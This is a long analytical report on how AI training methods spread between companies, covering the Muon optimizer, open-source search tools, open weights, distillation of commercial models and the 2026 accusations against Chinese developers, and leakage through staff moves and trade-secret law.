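Other teams' estimates of Muon's advantage over AdamW vary a lot. In Moonshot's experiments, reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Muon needed 52% of AdamW's computation to reach the same result. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), from Essential AI, found that Muon needs only 10–15% fewer tokens, with an advantage that holds or grows as the batch (the amount of text the model processes between updates) gets larger. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested models of 30 and 72 billion weights from Nvidia's Nemotron family. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the normal batch size and kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW didn't.

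The result least favourable to Muon comes from *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (October 2026), which compared it with AdamW by measured training time. AdamW did better on language, while Muon did better on images. Muon also did worse when the experimenters had only one randomly chosen group of settings, so it may need more careful tuning.

In that benchmark, the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time, far more than is typical for a large run. Muon orthogonalizes once per batch, however much text the batch contains. The extra work is at most 5m/B of the model's own computation, where m is the model's width and B is the number of tokens in a batch. Meta's Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights had a width of 16,384 and batches of 16 million tokens, so Muon would have added at most about 0.5%. For a small model with a width of 768 and batches of 8,192 tokens, it could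 add up to 47%.

The overhead on a cluster is higher than the formula suggests. *Dion* (2025) notes that the 0.5% figure assumes no two chips repeat the same work, but existing code for distributing Muon couldn't avoid this repetition. *Gram Newton-Schulz* estimates that orthogonalization takes between 2% and 17% of total training time, and provides free code that cuts the time for this step by 40–50%.

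Muon therefore seems most valuable to developers who train large models with large batches. Their adoption of it is fairly good evidence that it works, since a bad optimizer would cost them millions of dollars, although companies also copy each other. The factor of two is much less certain.

### Into the standard software

Few developers write their training software from scratch, so a method spreads much faster once the common libraries support it. Adding Muon to DeepSpeed, a library for training on many chips, took real work because DeepSpeed flattened all gradients into one long list before the optimizer received them. AdamW can use that list, but Muon needs the original matrix. According to PyTorch's blog, the developers moved Muon's calculation to a point before the flattening and labelled the weights that it should handle. In a test on a model with 3 billion weights, Muon also cut peak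 memory per chip by 9%, because, like Lion, it stores only one running figure per weight.

Nvidia had a related problem in its Megatron library, which used to slice the optimizer's data evenly across chips, so that no chip held a whole matrix. The new version gives each chip entire layers. Where a matrix is too big for that, developers can either have every chip repeat the full calculation or divide it among the chips, which then exchange results more often. Training Kimi K2's design on 256 chips was only 2% slower with Muon than with AdamW, not counting Muon's own arithmetic.

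Muon would remain available even if Jordan deleted the original code, because developers can also get it from PyTorch, Nvidia or Moonshot. The next improvement to it will probably reach them as a routine software update.

Code also spreads methods that never appear in a paper. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists 16 improvements, with a rough estimate of the seconds each one saved and the number of the public code change that introduced it. One commenter objected that the forum shouldn't help to advance open capability research "however trivially". The worry is reasonable in principle, but the code was already public.

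### When the model already knows the method

A published method also reaches people who never read about it, because developers train their models on public code and web pages, including papers and discussions. For GLM-5, Zhipu collected new snapshots of the major code-hosting sites, which gave it 28% more unique code than before. A model trained on many copies of Muon's code can reproduce it without looking it up, so a user who has never heard of Muon may get it by asking for a faster training program.

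Until recently, AI agents were bad at reproducing known improvements. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave them the program behind one speedrun record and asked them to reproduce the next, for 19 records in all. Its hints ranged from pseudocode to paper-like descriptions, but the models of the time struggled even with detailed hints.

They have become much better since. Prime Intellect's speedrun agents set their record largely by combining published methods. Many such methods are available, including *NorMuon*, a variant of Muon that also adapts the step size for each neuron. In astrophysics, Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 turned more than 20 papers into 3,000 lines of working code and found inconsistencies in the published formulas. This took about two hours, and Moonshot estimates that an experienced researcher would need one to two weeks.

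Using a published method takes less and less effort, and the developer of an agent can't easily prevent this. A company could train its model to refuse requests about AI research, but thousands of students and ordinary engineers do the same kind of work every day.

### Open copies of the search tools

The tools that find new methods spread in much the same way. Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve in May 2025 without releasing its code. Within days, the programmer Asankhaya Sharma had published OpenEvolve, an open version based on that description. The description was enough because the basic loop is simple. On one problem, packing 26 circles into a square, OpenEvolve scored 2.634, nearly matching AlphaEvolve's 2.635.

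Later that year, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used OpenEvolve on a problem that matters to any company running a mixture-of-experts model. Some experts are busier than others, so the software has to spread them across chips so that no chip sits idle, and adjust as traffic changes. DeepSeek's published program for this took about 540 milliseconds per run. An unpublished version from a frontier laboratory, which the team could also access, took 19.6 milliseconds. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), the team's paper, reports that OpenEvolve started from DeepSeek's program and found one that took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the load about as well.

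That is about five times as fast as the private version, and the search that found it took around five hours and cost less than $10. The result is narrow, because rearranging the experts is only a small part of running a model. But the Berkeley team achieved it without Google's code or the private laboratory's, by combining one company's published program with a free copy of another company's published idea.

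OpenEvolve normally sends its requests to a commercial model, whose provider could refuse them. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) instead uses a single open model with 8 billion weights and keeps training it during the search so that it gets better at the problem. It improved the best known results on two mathematical problems that AlphaEvolve had also worked on. Such a system can run on a private server without anyone else's permission, though it may still fail on problems that need a stronger model.

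### What open weights reveal

Anyone who downloads an open model can see its architecture, such as the number of layers and experts, because the model can't run without that information. They can also inspect the weights and test the model's behaviour as often as they like, including in ways that a company would block on its own service. They can train it further, too. DeepSpeed's developers used Moonshot's Moonlight to test their library's support for Muon, so they didn't have to train a model of their own.

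Developers study each other's designs. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has the same number of layers and the same type of attention as DeepSeek's V3. Moonshot made two main changes based on its own experiments. It used 384 experts instead of 256, and it halved the number of attention heads. The extra heads had improved the model only slightly and greatly increased the computation needed for long documents. Zhipu added DeepSeek's sparse attention, which processes only the most relevant parts of a long text, to GLM-5. It adapted its model with 20 billion tokens of training, while DeepSeek had used 944 billion for its own.

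Most of the process that produces a model's weights stays private. For Moonshot's Kimi K2, the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open such releases are, lists weights, a paper and some code, including the MuonClip optimizer, but not the full training pipeline. The training data isn't available either. Moonshot names four kinds of text in its report (web pages, code, mathematics and general knowledge) but doesn't give the proportions.

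The report gives more detail about one technique, in which a language model rewrites good documents in different styles so that the new model can learn more from them. A model trained once on each of ten rewritten versions answered 28.9% of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 23.8% for a model trained ten times on the original. A competitor can copy the idea, but to reproduce the data it would have to choose the documents and check the rewrites itself. If Epoch AI is right about the importance of data, the data is more valuable than the idea.

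Most failed experiments also go unpublished, although knowing about them can save a competitor a lot of money. Zhipu made a partial exception for GLM-5 by publishing its tests of attention methods that use less compute but that it rejected. One of these methods lowered the score on a long-document test from 75 to 45.

### Who still publishes

Google published the transformer in 2017, and for several years the large American laboratories described their models in detail. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the architecture, data and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI, along with more layers of approval.

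Some US companies still release open weights. OpenAI released two open models in August 2025 and described their architecture, but said little about their training. Nvidia publishes both models and methods, and benefits from doing so because it sells more chips when more people can train models. Meta has become less open. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source, and Meta kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private in April 2026.

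Most of the detailed reports on large models now come from China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued in a 2024 interview that secrecy gives only a short-lived advantage when technology moves this fast, and that publishing earns respect and attracts good researchers. Developers also have commercial reasons to be open. A foreign company that won't send its data to a Chinese server may still run a Chinese model on its own machines. An unusual design also needs help from outsiders before it runs well elsewhere. For example, Kimi K3's new type of attention didn't fit the usual way of storing earlier text, so Moonshot wrote the missing code and gave it to vLLM, a free program that many hosting companies use.

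These reasons could weaken. A company that expects to lead has more to lose by publishing than one that is catching up, and the Chinese developers have no obligation to keep publishing. If they stopped, they would protect only their future methods.

American companies already build on these releases. In early 2025 Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove Chinese political censorship and offered the result to its users. Later that year Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor acknowledged that its Composer 2 model had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to which Cursor added a great deal of its own training. Cursor could keep using and improving the model even if Moonshot closed down.

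### What a published recipe leaves out

The best historical evidence is Ben Cottier's *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), which examined how other developers came to build models like GPT-3. In May 2020, OpenAI published details of GPT-3 including its size, architecture, learning rates and mix of training data, but withheld the weights and training code. That is a lot of detail by today's standards, yet Meta's OPT-175B, the first model of the same size that researchers could obtain, didn't appear until May 2022.

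Cottier concluded that computing power was the main obstacle, followed by engineering expertise. Most of the developers used published work as a starting point for their own research, much as Moonshot and Zhipu later did with Muon, rather than trying to copy GPT-3 exactly.

Meta's published logbook of its training run gives a good idea of what the expertise involves. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. When the training error shot up, they went back to an earlier copy of the model and lowered the learning rate. They couldn't have learned from GPT-3's paper when to do this. More recently, Moonshot had trouble with attention scores that nobody could have read about in Jordan's post, because the problem appeared only in models far larger than the ones Jordan had trained.

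Some of this knowledge is now published too, as QK-Clip was, and agents can supply more of it. Moonshot says an early version of Kimi K3 did most of the team's kernel optimization late in the model's development, work that used to need scarce specialists. Cottier's second obstacle is therefore probably shrinking, though the first is not, at least for a developer who wants to train at the frontier.

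## What does distillation pass on, and how widely is it done?

Even with a good published recipe, a developer has to make its own training data and learn many details by experiment. Distillation lets it skip some of this work. The developer collects the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. Large developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model is controversial. American companies and government agencies accuse several Chinese developers of distilling Claude, GPT and other models without permission. The accused include Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek, which also publish some of the most detailed reports on how to train a large model.

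### Learning from probabilities and from text

Before a language model picks a token, it computes a probability for every token it could pick. A developer with the teacher's weights can record all these probabilities and train the student to match them. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who named distillation in 2015, explained the benefit with the example of an image classifier given a photo of a BMW. The classifier assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a much smaller one to "carrot", so even the probabilities of wrong answers contain information about which things are alike.

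A customer of a commercial model usually gets only the text, and the student trains on it as it would on any other text. For a question x and the teacher's answer y, the error is −log p_S(y|x), where p_S is the probability that the student gives to that answer. The less likely the answer was according to the student, the larger the error. If p_T is the teacher's probability for each answer, the average error is

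E[−log p_S(y|x)] = −Σ p_T log p_S

= −Σ p_T log p_T + Σ p_T log(p_T/p_S)

= H(p_T) + KL(p_T‖p_S).

The second line subtracts and adds back the same quantity. H(p_T), the teacher's entropy, measures how much the teacher's answers vary, and training the student can't change it. KL(p_T‖p_S), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero only when they match. So a student that gets better at predicting the teacher's text also gets closer to the teacher's probabilities, even though its developer never sees them.

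Suppose the teacher answers a question with A 80% of the time and with B 20% of the time. Three possible students would have these average errors (with natural logarithms):

| Student's probability of A | Teacher's entropy | Divergence | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.929 |

The student that almost always says A does worst, because its error is so large whenever the teacher says B.

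Training on text leads to the same result as training on probabilities but takes more queries. With the teacher's probabilities, a developer can read off the 80% from a single query. With text alone, 100 queries would give an estimate typically off by about four percentage points, and reducing that error to one point would take 1,600. In practice, developers ask many different questions once each, and the student picks up what the answers have in common.

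### Reasoning traces, filters and graders

The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches a student model very little. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, can run to thousands of tokens, and the student can learn from every step. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes an early example. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1. They used a cheaper OpenAI model to translate the answers, then trained a 72-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

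Most developers also filter the teacher's answers. If A is the correct answer in the example above and the developer discards every B, the student learns to always answer A and becomes more reliable than its teacher on that kind of question. Filtering also helps with problems that the teacher usually gets wrong. A teacher that solves a problem one time in five has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8^10), and the student trains only on the successes. Filtering works best for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. The equation still holds, but the student now approaches the filtered answers instead of the teacher's usual ones.

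The stronger model can also grade the student's answers. It scores several answers to each question against a list of criteria, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The student learns from its own mistakes, and may never see an answer written by the stronger model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude this way. It adds that some developers want the stronger model to write tasks instead, because reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of different practice problems.

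### What stays behind

Suppose a company's AI finds an optimizer that halves the cost of training, and the company sells access to the resulting model. A rival that distils the model may get much of its skill at programming, but the rival's next pretraining run will cost as much as before, because the rival can't tell from the model's answers which optimizer the company used. Similarly, nobody could learn from Gemini's answers how AlphaEvolve had divided up the matrix multiplication in Gemini's training.

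Even the behaviour passes on only partly, because the average in the equation covers only the questions the developer asked. A US State Department cable from April 2026, quoted in The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*, said that distilled models can seem comparable on selected benchmarks but "do not replicate the full performance of the original system". The cable was part of a campaign against distillation, but its claim is plausible. The student may also lack the teacher's refusals of dangerous requests if the developer never sampled them. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives this as one of its main safety concerns.

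A distilled model also becomes outdated as the original developer releases better ones. Anthropic says it released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, which redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. A developer that had obtained the training method could have kept improving its own model instead. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

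A distilled model can still help its owner find new methods if it has the skills that research needs. Most of the alleged campaigns concentrated on programming, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. A developer whose own model gains these skills can use it to run an AlphaEvolve-style search on its own chips, and the teacher's owner can't cut it off. The student doesn't have to match the teacher. Karpathy's agent kept only about 3% of its changes, so a weaker agent that is cheap to run may still find something, as long as there are enough chips for the experiments.

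Distillation may already be passing on the skill to make algorithmic improvements. Moonshot used an early version of Kimi K3 for most of its late-stage kernel optimization, and if the allegations that it distilled Claude are right, some of the model's skill at this work came from Claude. But Moonshot would have had a capable model anyway, and nobody outside the company can tell how much difference any distillation made.

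### The accusations of 2026

In 2024, according to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. The accusations became more specific in February 2026. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to Congress, and that Google had detected a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini. Anthropic published the most detailed figures and said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models.

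In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers about a larger campaign by operators it linked to Alibaba. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, puts it at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, through about 25,000 accounts. Anthropic's figures for the four companies are:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |
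| MiniMax | 13 million | Programming by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, programming, data analysis, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by SCSP, an American think tank that supports stronger defences, warns that these are a provider's allegations and that nobody else has verified them. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through technical data such as network addresses, and that in Moonshot's case the data matched the public profiles of senior staff, but it has not published the underlying records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

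The numbers are hard to interpret even if they are exact. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are about 14 times the number of examples in the Shanghai project, so they could have significantly improved one skill. But a company might also make that many requests just to compare its model with Claude. The millions of exchanges by MiniMax and Alibaba are much harder to explain as testing.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (another name for Zhipu) of distillation on an "industrial scale". According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), the agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

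The advisory calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The amount of text alone doesn't support this claim, since even ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2. But pretraining text is mostly ordinary web pages and code, and a well-chosen reasoning trace is far more useful per token. Distilled data could therefore be central to post-training and still be a tiny part of all the training data.

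The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies were more careful about the Chinese government's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered them. They also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 left out the cost of distilled data.

### OpenAI and Moonshot

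Moonshot has faced the most public accusations. In July 2026, days after it released Kimi K3, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the company had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and said that the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a pattern that a developer builds into its model's text, and a model trained on that text can pick it up. If the government published its tests for watermarks, outsiders could check this claim much more easily than counts of fraudulent accounts.

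On 30 September OpenAI separately accused people working for Moonshot of targeting the reasoning that OpenAI's models normally hide from users. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed a low level of suspicious activity on 1 July and counted 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July the number of users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it then stopped the campaign completely. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to these people but gave no technical evidence, and said it didn't know whether all the activity was connected.

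Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, more than a week before the campaign peaked, so most of the activity that OpenAI describes came too late to improve that model, though it could have helped a later one. This timing doesn't count against the White House's separate accusation about Fable.

### What Chinese developers publish themselves

The Reuters review is useful because it doesn't depend on American companies' logs. Reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They found distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist staff to prepare the data.

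In April 2025, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of agents working on programming problems, and trained a smaller model to organize such work.

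These examples leave little doubt that Chinese developers train on American models' outputs. They are much weaker evidence about the strongest Chinese models, because most of the students were small and the teachers were no longer the best available. The government documents encourage distillation in general, as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but they don't tell companies to distil American models.

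### Beijing's reply and the American defence of distillation

China's Commerce Ministry replied to the advisory the next day. A spokesperson said the accusations had no factual or legal basis, according to Sinocism's translation, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide. It accused Washington of double standards, saying American companies disclose in their own reports that they distil Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

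CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a note on an earlier statement about Kimi K3, points out that the ministry denied the distillation had happened while arguing that everyone does it. Chinese officials seem to have been more flexible in private. Reuters reports that at talks in Chengdu in July they defended distillation as standard and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

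The ministry is right about the technique. Anthropic calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", and Quartz (2026) quotes a White House statement that it plays a vital role in open innovation. The American complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. But Anthropic doesn't sell Claude commercially in China, so a Chinese developer can't buy access on the normal terms, and the ministry regards such geographic limits as unfair in themselves. The two governments therefore disagree partly about whether a company may choose its customers, and evidence about accounts can't settle that question.

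Some Americans also defend distillation, for different reasons. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls "distillation attack" a horrible term because it could discredit a technique that universities and businesses need. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that making models impossible to distil would protect two or three leading companies at the expense of every other American developer. This argument could be extended to say that American developers of open-weight models should distil the leading models too. If they obey the terms of service and their Chinese competitors don't, they will probably fall behind, and more American businesses will build on Chinese models.

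One objection is that somebody has to pay to train the teacher model. Anthropic told lawmakers that distillation turns hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment into a subsidy for competitors. American competitors would benefit from the same subsidy. The leading companies could respond by selling less access, but that would also hurt their customers. Licensing distillation for a fee might suit both sides better, but the fee would have to cover the business that the teacher's developer later loses to the student model.

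If the accusations are right, American companies that build on Chinese open models, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, may already be getting some of Claude's skills second-hand.

### How much of the catch-up does it explain?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The China analyst Kyle Chan told a House committee in April that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and pointed to published Chinese innovations that American researchers recognize. Fedasiuk attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

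The timing doesn't fit the official's view very well. On an index of model capability charted by SCSP, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. According to the advisory, the campaigns began in late 2024, so most of the narrowing came before them. This is only rough evidence, since distillation may have begun earlier without anyone noticing, and the gap might have grown even more without it. SCSP says such data can't separate Chinese developers' own progress from gains due to distillation.

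A better test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. Only the accused companies could do this for their own models, and they have no reason to publish the result. Distillation probably matters a lot for skills added in post-training, such as agentic programming, and much less for pretraining efficiency. For example, Moonshot's fix for attention scores and DeepSeek's memory-saving attention can't have come from imitating Claude's answers.

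### Can a company sell answers and keep them out of training data?

The simplest defence is a contract. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict doing so without its permission. These terms probably deter large American companies, which a competitor can sue, but they do much less to deter a developer abroad that signs up under a false name. They also bind only the customer. If a customer posts a program written by Claude on a public website, a developer that has never had an account may collect it along with millions of other files and train on it.

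Companies have therefore added checks on who opens an account and systems that look for patterns of large-scale collection, and they now share information with each other. These measures can make collecting millions of answers slower and more expensive, but they can't do much about small datasets. The Shanghai project started from about 5,000 answers, which a busy software company might get from a model in a day of normal work.

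Hiding the reasoning protects some of the most valuable text, and OpenAI's account of the July campaign suggests that competitors want it badly. But a student model can still learn from what the customer has to see, which includes the final answer, the finished code and the commands that an agent runs. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't stop anyone from using the model as a grader, because the score is what the customer has paid for.

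More aggressively, the American agencies suggest giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. Such mistakes could easily outnumber the correct detections. Suppose a company has 10 million customers, 25,000 of whom are distillers. If its system wrongly flags 1% of the honest customers, about 100,000 of them will get altered answers, four times the number of distillers.

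The remaining option is government action. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues for minimum defensive standards across the industry, so that distillers can't move to the company with the weakest checks. Fedasiuk proposes sanctioning companies for large-scale fraud but keeping distillation legal, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's outputs into training data and a ban would be unenforceable. Sokhansanj's *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict models.

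Uren doubts that anything short of an outright ban on access will have much effect, because so many people in China besides AI developers will pay to use American models. Sanctions on named companies look more promising to Uren, but they are also a bargaining chip in trade policy. In June the administration planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but then held back to avoid a confrontation with Beijing.

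These defences may be worthwhile for a company that only wants to stay ahead. If each new model takes competitors a few months longer to distil, the company can charge more for it during those months. The defences are far less useful for stopping improvement across the field. A company that ended its own research but kept selling its best model would keep supplying training data to everyone still doing research. It could also withdraw the model and give up the revenue, but competitors would keep the answers they had already collected and any models they had trained on them.

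## How do unpublished methods leave a company, and can security keep them in?

A company can end distillation of a model by no longer selling it, but its staff still know how they built it. They talk to friends at other companies, and some change jobs. Many methods never appear in a paper and leave no trace in a model's answers, and those probably leave the company mainly through its staff.

### What people carry

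Some of this knowledge is what sociologists call tacit, meaning that people can use it but can't fully put it into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser from published descriptions. In *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins reported that no team had succeeded using written sources alone. Every team that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser.

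Training a large model takes a lot of skill that comes from experience, as Meta's logbook for OPT-175B shows. An engineer who has been through a dozen failed runs decides faster and better how to handle the next one, and takes that skill to the next employer.

Staff also remember what didn't work. They forget the details of most failed experiments, but an engineer will remember that the team spent three months on a promising architecture that failed when scaled up. A single remark about it could save a new employer those three months, without the engineer taking any documents.

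Other methods are short enough to say aloud. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give a 30-minute call as an example of how people can share an insight. Explaining Muon would have taken less time. An engineer who heard that orthogonalizing the momentum beats AdamW, and that Newton–Schulz iteration does the orthogonalization with little compute, could have started testing it the same day.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and his co-author Anders write in *How useful is the information you get* that researchers at frontier companies occasionally volunteer what seem to be leaks of important proprietary information. Shlegeris also hears a lot about one company from friends at another. This is one well-connected person's account, but few people who receive leaks write about them.

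### Researchers who change employers

In June 2026 two of Google's best-known AI researchers announced, about a day apart, that they were leaving for competitors. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI (Moyo, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*, 2026). John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years (Constantin, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, 2026).

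Shazeer co-wrote the transformer paper with seven others and presumably knew as much as anyone about how Google trains Gemini. 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) reports that Google paid about $2.7 billion to bring him back from the start-up Character.AI and kept him for less than two years. It also reports that Karpathy, who was working independently during the autoresearch experiment in March, joined Anthropic's pretraining team on 19 May.

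Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* adds the example of Lilian Weng, the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines Lab within a year. She was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement.

Companies were already hiring from each other at this rate in 2025. In a memo that CNBC published that summer, Mark Zuckerberg named 11 recruits to Meta's new superintelligence group, seven of them from OpenAI. Several of Meta's recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Anyone who moves from OpenAI to Meta and back can carry ideas in both directions.

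No public evidence shows which methods moved with any of these people. They normally sign confidentiality agreements, and most of them probably leave their documents behind. But they can't avoid using their judgement about which ideas are worth trying, and that judgement is a large part of what a new employer pays for.

### What the law can stop

California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and much of Google's AI staff work, doesn't enforce the non-compete agreements that employers in many other places use to keep departing employees away from competitors for a while. A state law from 1872 voids almost any contract that stops someone from practising a lawful profession, and since 2024 it has explicitly covered agreements signed in other states. An engineer can therefore leave OpenAI on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. The law professor Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this rule helped Silicon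 Valley outgrow the technology district around Boston by letting know-how move more freely between companies.

Google DeepMind has more control over its staff in London. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the company used non-competes to keep some of them from joining competitors for up to a year, on full pay. At the pace of progress that Epoch AI estimated, much of what an employee knew would be out of date after a year.

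Trade-secret law applies in California too, but it protects files much better than know-how. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a company can sue someone who acquires, discloses or uses its secrets by improper means, if it took reasonable steps to protect them. The Act expressly allows reverse engineering and independent discovery. It also doesn't let courts block people from taking a job merely because of what they know.

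Elon Musk's company xAI tested these limits in 2025 by suing a former engineer, Xuechen Li, for allegedly taking secrets about its Grok model, and then suing OpenAI, which had recruited Li. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reports that Lin found no allegations about what OpenAI itself had done. xAI tried again, focusing on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, and lost for good on 15 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Lin considered it routine for an employer to ask candidates about their past projects.

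The ruling found only that xAI hadn't alleged enough to connect OpenAI to the secrets. It didn't decide whether any secrets had left xAI. Even with better allegations, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used the secrets, which Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* predicts will be one of the hardest questions in such cases. A stolen optimizer runs on the rival's private servers, where outsiders can't see it.

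A company has a better chance if it can point to the competitor's own conduct. Apple accuses OpenAI of using internal Apple codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. The judge said in October that he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). But that case is about hardware, and an injunction against using a component is much easier to enforce than one against using an idea.

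Criminal prosecution can succeed against the clearest thefts, but it is slow. In 2022 and 2023 Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who was also starting an AI company in China, took thousands of pages of internal documents. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that prosecutors identified 105 of the documents as trade secrets about Google's AI chips and supercomputers. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government.

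Ding received a prison sentence of a year less one day and was ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing. The stolen documents were more than three years old by the sentencing. The theft succeeded even though, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

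### How fast industrial secrets leaked before AI

The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American manufacturing firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). He found that rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Details of how it worked generally leaked out within about a year of its development. The information spread through suppliers, customers, patent applications, reverse engineering, staff who changed jobs and informal talk between engineers.

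A company that learns how a rival's product works still has to make its own version. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) studied 48 products and found that imitating one cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. A leak therefore saved a rival only some of the work. The saving is probably larger for a method that fits in a few lines of code, and smaller for a whole training pipeline.

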